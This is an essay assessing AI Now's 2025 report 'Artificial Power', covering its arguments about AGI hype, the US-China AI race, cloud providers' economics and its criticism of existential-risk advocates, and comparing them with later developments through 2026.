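# AI Now's "Artificial Power": the argument that AGI and inevitability narratives concentrate corporate power

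## The report and its case against talk of AGI and an AI race

*Artificial Power*, by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, is a report on the political and economic power of the artificial intelligence industry. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, published it on 3 June 2025 as that year's "Landscape" report. *Artificial Power* argues that a handful of large American companies have strengthened their power by claiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is close; that the United States has to get there before China; and that resistance is pointless because AGI is coming anyway. Much of the report attacks the idea that AI's current course is inevitable, which the authors think keeps people from asking for a different one.

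Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University in 2017 to study how AI affects civil rights, labour, safety and infrastructure, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. It became independent in mid-2022. Foundations fund the institute, and it takes no money from companies, which is nearly a requirement for the kind of work it publishes. Kak and Myers West are now its co-executive directors, and Brennan is its senior director.

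Kak had spent fifteen years on technology policy in government, industry and civil society, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe. Both Kak and Myers West served as senior advisers on AI at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law. ChatGPT came out during the AI Now group's last month there. The experience shows in their writing, where they ask who owns the data centre a chatbot runs on, while another critic might ask whether its answers are accurate.

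The AI Now Institute had set out most of that approach two years earlier in *Confronting Tech Power*, published in April 2023, which held that "there is no AI without Big Tech" and gave three reasons. The largest companies hold the most data about people's behaviour. They also own the computing power, so AI start-ups rent servers from the firms they hope to challenge, and mostly compete to be bought by one of them ("barnacles on the hull of Big Tech"). Finally, they have a geopolitical advantage, because officials have come to treat them as national assets in a contest with China, to be boosted and never restrained. The 2023 report also disputed the idea that AI is unstoppable, using facial recognition as an example. Its spread had seemed inevitable in 2018, until local campaigns persuaded cities across the United States to ban it.

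By 2025, AI Now thought events had proved it right. In early 2023, new competitors had seemed ready to disrupt the market. Two years later, the main players were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI with Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic with Amazon's and Google's. "Artificial Power" attributes this concentration to how AI is developed. Since about 2012, developers have found that they can improve AI substantially just by adding data and computing power. This approach, which the report calls the "bigger-is-better" paradigm, favors companies that already own the data and the computers.

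The AI Now Institute gives the title "Artificial Power" two meanings. The first is that AI has given a few companies real power over markets, workplaces and public agencies. The second is that this power is artificial because it is "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". AI Now acknowledges that the two can conflict, since a company whose product barely works shouldn't be much of a threat, but it thinks the threat comes from somewhere other than the product. It wants to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. In its five-part roadmap for action, it calls for making AI a fight about "power, not progress". AI Now says its case holds "whether or not the technology even works well", and adds that it often doesn't. The strength of the case depends largely on how far the first claim can stand without the second.

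### The argument about AGI

AI Now's "Artificial Power" begins its case against AGI talk with the claim that AI companies constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away". That is an exaggeration even by the report's own references, which include a claim of "as little as two years" and a forecast of five to ten years from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. But the argument still holds with the longer dates, because it depends on a widespread belief that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. Officials who believe this have an excuse to do nothing while existing systems are already affecting people.

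"Artificial Power" then questions what AGI means. The term dates from 1997, when it marked a contrast with "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules in one narrow field. OpenAI and others revived it in the 2010s. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now writes of "geniuses in a data center" who will cure diseases. Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a press report cited in "Artificial Power", agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. One definition could be met decades before the other, or without the other ever being met. A forecast of AGI that doesn't specify a definition is hard to prove wrong.

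A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers supports the report on this point. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that machines could do every *occupation* by 2116. The forecasts are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions ought to mean nearly the same thing.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint from inside the research community in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, which the report cites. They argue that chasing a goal nobody has defined is "supercharging bad science", and they want researchers to state their specific goals. Their criticism is of AGI as a research goal, and it would hold even if someone achieved AGI.

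"Artificial Power" argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it outranks everything else. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his defence of the energy that data centres use. Schmidt said that human beings aren't set up to coordinate on climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it, so the country should build more data centres. The report argues that climate change is largely a problem of political will, international cooperation and paying to rehouse people, and that AGI supplies none of these. It adds that people who promised technical fixes for social problems used to have to explain how the fixes would work, while believers in AGI can leave that to the AGI.

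This seems to me the kind of reasoning that deserves the label "unfalsifiable", and it doesn't depend on AI being weak.

 

Schmidt's case needs a further premise, that better technology can stand in for agreement between governments, and stronger AI would not supply it.

"Artificial Power" argues that if AGI always seems about to arrive, investors have a reason to keep paying for chips and data centres, and governments have a reason to contribute public money and hold back on rules. It adds that warnings that AI could wipe out humanity reinforce the same belief in all-powerful systems. Because building AI this way takes data and computing power, the report argues, the gains go to whoever already has both.

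This step in the argument has the least evidence. "Artificial Power" shows that AGI talk and generous government support arrived together, and it cites a March 2025 interview in which Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, discussed AGI's approach with the journalist Ezra Klein. It doesn't show how much of the money would have come anyway from companies that simply expected to sell a lot of software.

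*Artificial Power* also argues that treating AGI as the answer to every hard problem devalues other expertise, because people who know AI start to pass for experts on everything else. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents for a say over facial recognition in schools. In the report's clearest example, researchers announced in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and soon afterwards two materials chemists found systematic errors in the work. One case isn't enough to establish that AI specialists usually get other people's fields wrong, but it is a reason to have someone from the field check their claims.

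"Artificial Power" cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration started in the 1980s, as a precedent. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI. They spent a billion dollars of public money, and the program failed to meet its own goals. The politics look similar today, with China in Japan's place, but the technical parallel is weaker. The report stresses that progress then, as now, depended on scaling up computing power and data. However, the failure of 1980s machines to deliver what their backers promised doesn't settle how much today's machines can deliver.

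### The arms race

According to the AI Now Institute (2025), companies have warned of a race with China whenever Congress has come close to regulating them since the mid-2010s. They used the warning against a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a broad bill on AI accountability. In a text included in the papers of a House hearing, the AI Now Institute (2025) counters that President Biden's executive order on competition treated a competitive technology industry as the best way to serve the national interest, and by that reasoning breaking up a monopoly helps the country in the race.

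"Artificial Power" calls the newer use of the same idea "AI arms race 2.0". Companies once invoked China to keep the government out of their business. Now they also invoke it to seek industrial policy, which is government help such as investment, subsidies and export controls. The report traces this policy to the Biden administration and says President Trump escalated it while dropping Biden's conditions. Trump's order of January 2025 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". OpenAI has also used this argument about copyright, telling the government that a broader right to train on copyrighted work is a matter of national security. The report predicted that Google would say much the same about court-ordered break-ups.

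A later brief from the research institute Data & Society (2026) found the government intervening in the market on an extraordinary scale to support AI, and concluded that deregulation was the wrong name for what Trump was doing. That fits the "2.0" diagnosis well, but it isn't fully independent support, because Brian J. Chen, who wrote the brief, also contributed to *Artificial Power*.

Export controls fit the report's case less neatly, as the authors concede. Limits on selling advanced chips abroad close off a huge market for American hardware companies, and have left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that every nation should have its own AI, presumably running on Nvidia's chips. So the race argument helps some companies but costs others, including Nvidia, a great deal of money, which it probably wouldn't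 do if the industry had invented it for its own benefit.

The report mostly passes over the case that the race is real. Amodei, whom it quotes as an example of the rhetoric, fears that authoritarian governments could use AI to gain military dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account, describes how officials came to worry that China might reach AGI first and use it as a strategic tool, and how that worry contributed to the sweeping chip controls of October 2022. People with no financial stake in AI can share this fear. The rivalry is also close. By late 2026, the best openly downloadable models were Chinese, some months behind the leading American models.

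Phenomenal World (2025) judged that US chip controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and saw the Trump administration turning towards exporting American AI technology instead. Chinese labs had also been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Policy tightened again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access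 to chips in overseas data centres entirely.

If that is right, computing power is a bottleneck and Washington can restrict access to it. The rule also heavily regulates an industry that supposedly uses China to escape regulation. The older argument against privacy and antitrust law still fails, because a country can be in a serious race and pass a data-protection act. Anyone who says otherwise has to show that the act would slow the country down, and mentioning China is not enough to show this.

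### The survey and the proofs

"Artificial Power" relies heavily on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, to argue that AGI is not near. It reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, and that 84 percent thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for it.

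The first figure matches the AAAI's own wording, but the report may overstate the sample size. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, 67 percent of them mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36 percent those for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which includes a warning about self-selection. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76 percent figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, not the "nearly five hundred" that the report mentions.

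The 84 percent figure needs caution for a different reason. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the question as whether neural networks *alone* would be enough. The vast majority said no, and most wanted a large amount of older, rule-based AI as well. Someone with that opinion about how to build AGI could still expect it in five years from a combination of the two approaches.

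"Artificial Power" would have been better served by another result from the survey, in which 77 percent preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. That result supports the report's politics and doesn't depend on a prediction about the technology.

The report's predictions have held up poorly. It says that AGI mythology "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", and endorses the view that AI cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. It dismisses FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, as a test of closed-ended questions. It also cites Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who complained that such tests reward obedient students rather than bold thinkers.

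On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science for more than twenty years. The proof implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved using AI. Neither problem had a known solution that AI could have remixed.

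"Artificial Power" is still partly right about tests. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in treating cancer or negotiating a climate treaty. A mathematical proof can be checked line by line, and the Unique Games proof came with a version that the program Lean can check, but a cancer treatment needs years of trials and a climate treaty needs signatures. Still, "shallow" is no longer a reasonable description of the best systems, and a reader who accepted it in June 2025 would have been badly surprised sixteen months later.

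### Who gains, and what is true

AI Now would probably answer that it never needed to win that argument. "Artificial Power" complains that AGI is too vague to debate on its merits and calls it "more urgent" to ask whom the focus on AGI serves. That's a good question, but a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. The profit is a reason to look for independent evidence. In 2025 AI Now had such evidence in the opinions of the AAAI's members, who agreed with it. The mathematics of 2026 is better evidence about what AI can do than either the companies' interests or the members' opinions.

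Some of the report's argument depends on AI being weak. If the systems are as capable as their makers say, investment in them looks less like the product of a myth, and officials who prepare for AGI look less gullible. The complaint about displaced expertise is also harder to make in fields where AI outperforms the experts, although nurses and parents would still have a claim to be heard, because the results affect them and their children.

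Other parts of the case hold without that support. Schmidt's reasoning about climate change is still incomplete, and a definition of AGI in terms of profit is still a strange guide to public policy. Lazar and Pascal's *AGI and Democracy* takes seriously the possibility that developers will build AGI within a few years, and for that reason asks whether democracies should allow the attempt at all. The argument about concentrated power gets stronger as the technology improves. *Artificial Power* says in passing that the few companies that control data and computing would hold still more power "if AGI ever were achieved".

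## Why the largest companies are said to win whether AI booms or fails

The AI Now Institute argues that the companies that own the computing infrastructure would come out ahead even if AGI never arrived and the AI boom ended. These are the hyperscalers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run it at the largest scale. In AI Now's view, they can afford to gamble on AI because "the house always wins". The argument appears in "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", the second chapter of the *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), which is the full text of *Artificial Power*.

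The argument can be set out as a table of payoffs, although AI Now doesn't present it that way. Most of the entries come directly from the chapter, but the effects of a collapse on AI developers and state budgets are inferences from it.

| | If AI booms | If demand for AI collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Rent out computing, share in developers' revenue, sell AI through products people already use | Cancel leases, put data centres to other uses, rely on public support |
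| AI developers | Grow, but pay cloud owners for every answer their models produce | Still owe billions for computing, with no older business to fall back on |
| Utilities | Sell more power | Keep plants and lines built for customers who have left |
| Ratepayers (a utility's customers) | Pay higher bills, partly to cover data centres' discounts | Pay for plants nobody needs |
| State budgets | Give up tax revenue in return for promised development | Have given up the revenue and lose the development |

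### What the cloud owners earn

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on rented computing power, and they need more of it every time someone asks a model a question. Microsoft let OpenAI use its servers at a fraction of the cost. In exchange, OpenAI committed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and to give Microsoft part of its future revenue.

Microsoft and OpenAI had loosened their arrangement by 2025, but AI Now says Microsoft was still entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and future profits, up to $92 billion. If a customer paid OpenAI $100, Microsoft could collect $20 and also charge OpenAI for the computing.

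Money has since moved much as AI Now expected. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was about as much as OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter, which was also $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

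Amazon also made a net profit of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes most of that to gains on Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

The largest companies also control the routes to customers. Microsoft can sell its Copilot assistant inside office software that businesses already use, and Google can put its Gemini model into a search engine that a federal court found to be an illegal monopoly in 2024. Smaller suppliers also bring them customers. In AI Now's example, Deloitte has a partnership with Google's cloud and would find it easiest to use Gemini in its government contracts. A start-up with an equally good model has to persuade each of these customers to switch.

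In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek seemed to threaten the largest companies' advantage by releasing a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Shares in Nvidia fell nearly 17 percent in a day. Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's rose, and AI Now thinks the investors behind those gains understood the market. While computing is scarce, its owners can charge a lot for it. When models become cheaper to run, the owners' costs fall, and people may use so much more AI that total demand for computing rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described AI as "a commodity we just can't get enough of" and predicted the same rise in demand.

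So far Nadella has been right about the spending. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend $300 billion on AI data centres and infrastructure in 2025. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, puts the expected figure for 2026 at $745 billion. But the paradox doesn't always hold. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, people have to use it more than ten times as much before demand for computing grows. And a company that has just filled a building with expensive chips doesn't gain when computing becomes cheap, because it can then charge less for the use of those chips.

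### Who pays if demand collapses

AI Now argues that the largest companies could limit their losses if AI fails, partly because they rent some of their data centres and can cancel or decline to renew the leases, as Microsoft did after its exclusive arrangement with OpenAI ended. They could use other data centres for ordinary cloud work, although AI Now concedes that this is harder with the hot, specialised chip clusters used for AI. Smaller cloud companies also absorb some of the risk. CoreWeave, for example, which has Nvidia as an investor, carries heavy debt and depends almost entirely on big customers such as Microsoft, with which it is also trying to compete.

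Utilities can't scale back as easily. They are planning billions of dollars of new infrastructure, based partly on forecasts that AI Now considers inflated. Analysts expected data centres to add 80 gigawatts of demand in five years, while a single Texas utility reported requests for 82 gigawatts. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same data centre, and each utility may count it.

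Minimum contracts for large customers such as data centres last two years on average. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on equipment for a data centre and plans to recover the cost over thirty years, at $20 million a year before interest. If the data centre leaves after two years, the utility still has $560 million to recover. Unless regulators make the utility's shareholders absorb it, the remaining customers will pay.

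AI Now argues that households are already paying during the boom. It draws on *Extracting Profits from the Public*, in which Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe describe how utilities offer data centres special rates and may then raise other customers' rates to make up the difference. Regulators often approve these contracts in uncontested hearings, with the details kept confidential. Data centres can lower their bills further by using less power during the hours when the utility measures demand to set its charges.

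AI Now's evidence on household bills is weaker than its account of the contracts. It blames data centres for six rate increases in Georgia in less than two years, which raised ordinary bills by 37 percent. But Georgia's customers were also paying for two new Vogtle nuclear reactors, which opened years late and far over budget. In Virginia, the increase it cites of up to ten dollars a month was still a proposal.

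A big new customer can lower other people's bills, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed and can be shared among more customers. The effect depends on whether the data centre pays for everything the utility has to build for it. Outsiders can't check that while the contracts are secret, which is a good argument for publishing them.

### The Indiana example

States lose money more directly, through tax breaks. At least thirty-two offer them to data centres, and AI Now says Texas's could cost the state $1 billion in 2025. Its most detailed example is Indiana, which passed a law in 2019 exempting data centres from sales tax on equipment and energy for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7 percent sales tax on their electricity.

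Indiana Michigan Power, a local utility, estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would spend $492.6 million a year on electricity. The tax on that would be about $34.5 million a year, or $1.7 billion over fifty years. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, in the utility's territory, could eventually use twice as much power.

The arithmetic is right, but fifty years of payments are worth less than the same sum paid today. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the exemption is worth about $630 million today. But that figure leaves out the exemption for equipment. AI Now puts the cost of a 100-megawatt facility at up to $1.4 billion, so one ten times the size might cost $14 billion. If half of that were taxable equipment, the state would give up another $490 million, most of it in the first few years.

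Indiana loses this money only if the data centre would have come without the exemption. The report has evidence on both sides. A Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites told the New York Times that they could not remember tax incentives ever deciding a location. But an investigation into Meta's $10 billion campus in Louisiana found that the project was a "non-starter" without a sales tax exemption. AI Now reasons that few states have the right cost, climate and safety from natural disasters, so those that do could demand better terms. That seems plausible for the best sites, but a state with less to offer might lose the project.

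### Too big to fail

The federal government would be the last protection against a collapse. AI Now observes that seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500 in 2025, so the end of the boom would hurt anyone with a pension in an index fund. It thinks that AI companies want to be "too big to fail", as the banks were in 2008, and that the supposed race with China also makes them look too strategically important to fail.

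OpenAI gave this suspicion some support in November 2025, when it called for a government backstop for its data-centre financing and then withdrew the request. Kak and a co-author responded in the Wall Street Journal, and the co-author wrote in a post that the AI Now Institute shared that "a slow bailout for AI firms is already underway". "Bailout" is a strong word for tax breaks and help with permits. Those are subsidies to a growing industry, and we can't tell from them whether Congress would rescue it if it were failing.

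### Demand was real

AI Now called AI a bubble, a technology with "little market demand" in an industry "without a clear business model or pathway to profitability". AI Now was wrong about demand. OpenAI took in $10 billion in one quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and more than half of its revenue now comes from businesses.

AI Now was more accurate about OpenAI's profits. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported that the company's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in that quarter. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The article adds that these losses exclude $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue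 hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, concluded that the company "remains far off from profitability".

Anthropic is harder for AI Now to explain. It took in $17 billion in the same quarter, more than eleven times as much as a year before, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $536 million in the third, after a $5 billion charge for hardware it had to buy at a premium and $2 billion for matching its employees' donations. Excluding charitable giving and pay in shares, it made $2.5 billion.

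More than 1,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). AI Now attributed much of the corporate demand of 2025 to a fear of missing out. That may account for some of these contracts, but it is a weak explanation for elevenfold growth. By late 2026, at least one AI developer had a business model based on selling AI to companies that wanted it.

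### Are the giants hedged?

The largest companies look less hedged against losses if AI fails than they did in 2025. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Some of that has nothing to do with data centres, but most of it is a bet on AI. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that haven't begun, some of which run for thirty years. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

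Alphabet and Meta also have negative free cash flow, which means they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in. They can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years. But they are paying for the expansion with savings, borrowing or new shares, and they can't do that indefinitely. AI Now's point about cancellable leases was reasonable when Microsoft was dropping a few of them, but it is much less reassuring to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in leases still to start.

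The cloud owners have passed some of the risk to AI developers. By November 2026, Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year, compared with annualised revenue of about $81 billion, and some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic will also pay for the fuel at its planned gas-powered data centres, a cost that AI Now expected ratepayers to bear.

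These contracts protect Google and Amazon only as long as Anthropic can pay. Microsoft's $250 billion cloud order from OpenAI has the same weakness, because OpenAI was losing more money than it took in. OpenAI also accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its biggest AI customer and be left with the data centres it had built to serve OpenAI.

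The largest companies would lose a great deal in a crash, so "heads I win, tails you lose" is too strong if it means they would profit from one. AI Now can defend the narrower claim that Alphabet and Microsoft would probably survive because they have income from search, advertising and office software, while a developer or a small cloud company might not. Oracle, which doesn't expect positive free cash flow until 2028, has less to fall back on. The survivors could then buy chips, buildings and whole companies cheaply.

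### Cheaper models and competition

AI Now's argument also assumes that better AI will keep requiring more computing, but DeepSeek seemed to show that a clever rival could compete without the largest data centres. AI Now replies that DeepSeek saved computing in the final training run, but that models still need large amounts of computing to reason well at length before answering. It also mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek "distilled" its model from OpenAI's o1, or trained it on o1's answers, in which case the cheaper model depended on OpenAI having already built an expensive one.

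Anthropic's spending also suggests that developers still depend on the cloud owners despite gains in efficiency. Computing is its largest operating expense, according to EconoTimes, and its agents, which carry out tasks for users, need more of it than its other products. Even if a rival found a much cheaper way to train models, it would still pay for computing each time a customer used one.

AI developers compete fiercely. OpenAI recovered ground in 2026 with new models and aggressive price cuts while Anthropic's growth slowed, and Google's latest model beats one of Anthropic's on several tests. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft has also released seven models of its own. This competition is good for customers, and it fits AI Now's prediction that models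 would become a commodity, leaving much of the profit to whoever owns the computing power and the distribution channels.

The prediction fits Anthropic less well. In 2025, Brennan and colleagues still identified it by its backers, Amazon and Google. In November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion in a share sale that CBS News called a record (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The market briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). It buys computing from Google, Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms, and it plans to build its own data centres.

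### A bubble and lasting dominance

A market can be in a bubble, meaning that investors have paid more than future earnings justify, and still be dominated by a few companies that control what everyone else needs. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value after the dot-com boom, but the company went on to dominate online shopping. Investors were right to expect that people would buy things on the internet, even though they overpaid for the shares in 1999.

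Something similar could happen with AI. At $2 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 25 times its annualised revenue. That valuation is high enough that its shares could fall by half even if its product is excellent and it keeps all its customers.

AI Now's claim that the largest companies will dominate is hard to reconcile with its other claim, that hardly anyone wants the product. Control of computing gives a company little power over people who have no use for it. If demand had been as weak as AI Now thought in 2025, the largest companies would have ended up with many expensive, unused data centers. Revenue in 2026 undermines the claim about demand and makes the warning about dominance more serious. It also gives Anthropic the means to depend less on its suppliers, which could make it another of the giant companies that worry AI Now.

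## The report's criticism of AI safety and the replies

Some people fear that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control (existential risk, or x-risk). *Artificial Power* treats them mostly as part of the problem, although they share AI Now's distrust of AI companies and many of them want outsiders to test the companies' models. According to the AI Now Institute, the people who warn most loudly about x-risk have done as much as anyone to "prop up and speed along industry development".

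AI Now accuses people who warn that AI could cause human extinction of advertising AI, feeding the race with China, distracting governments from present harms and leaving safety work to the industry. It also accuses companies of asking for regulation and then fighting it. A researcher who quits a laboratory over extinction risk and a chief executive who mentions it to Congress may use the same words, and AI Now often groups them together, but several of its accusations fit the executive much better.

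### Warnings as advertising

AI Now says that warnings about existential risk have a "Streisand effect", in which people hear that AI could end the world, conclude that it must be very powerful, and adopt it. The term comes from Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house led hundreds of thousands of people to look at it. AI Now's example is OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which mentioned both the enormous good and the enormous damage that human-level AI could do. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blaming the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else.

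AI Now doesn't measure whether the warnings help sell AI. Autumn 2026 provided a rough test. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that increasingly capable AI with the wrong goals could cause "catastrophic damage" (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026, *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*). Two months later, investors bought Anthropic's shares in a record sale. As AI Now would have predicted, the warning didn't scare them off, but Anthropic's elevenfold revenue growth is a simpler explanation for their enthusiasm.

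Many powerful people in the industry want the warnings to stop, which suggests that they don't see them as good advertising. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes two technology investors who became advisers to President Trump. David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful". Krishnan's remark resembles the argument of *Artificial Power*, but he was defending a government that wanted fewer rules. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to promote the attacks on people who warned about AI that September.

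The charge is more plausible in a narrower form, that fear of AI could help one company while hurting its industry. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so a customer who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to prefer it. Fear could also help large companies keep their models closed. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated.

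### The race with China

AI Now argues that warnings about existential risk contributed to the AI arms race and helped to justify export controls, because a government that believes AI could threaten everyone may conclude that it must keep AI away from its rivals. It points to Amodei, who wanted to speed up American leadership in AI because he feared authoritarian governments.

But Amodei was worried there about who would control powerful AI. If nobody could control it, and it would be as deadly to its builders as to their enemies, neither country would gain by building it first, and each would have a reason to want the other to slow down. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei also called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety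 Challenge* (Millar, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown.

The charge is fair to Amodei's earlier argument, but not to researchers who want an international agreement. The race also doesn't seem to depend on warnings about existential risk, since the Trump administration escalated it while Sacks and Krishnan were dismissing those warnings.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

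AI Now says existential risk took over AI policy in 2023 and often drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing, so governments focused less on enforcing existing laws. It quotes a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave in London on 1 November 2023, during the UK's AI Safety Summit. Harris called the existential threats "profound" but said other threats were already causing harm and "also feel existential" to many people.

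Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capabilities and how likely and serious various outcomes would be.

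The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. Every group in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

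One exception was in the second study, where extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction.

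The experiments partly support AI Now's claim that the warnings work as advertising, since they did make AI seem more powerful. They are also good evidence against the idea that a person who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias. But AI Now was mainly criticizing governments, and a legislature has less capacity than a newspaper reader to attend to a second concern. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same reservation, noting that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

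AI Now's own account contains the best evidence of how a government handled x-risk alongside other AI concerns. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris spoke. AI Now calls the order a bright spot because it gave the public ways to hold the government's own use of AI to account. The order also set a computing threshold for the most advanced models, which California later adapted for a bill about catastrophic risk. The White House thus dealt with both public accountability and x-risk in one document, at a time when x-risk was supposedly crowding out everything else. Congress passed no major law on either, so it is hard to say that one took the other's place.

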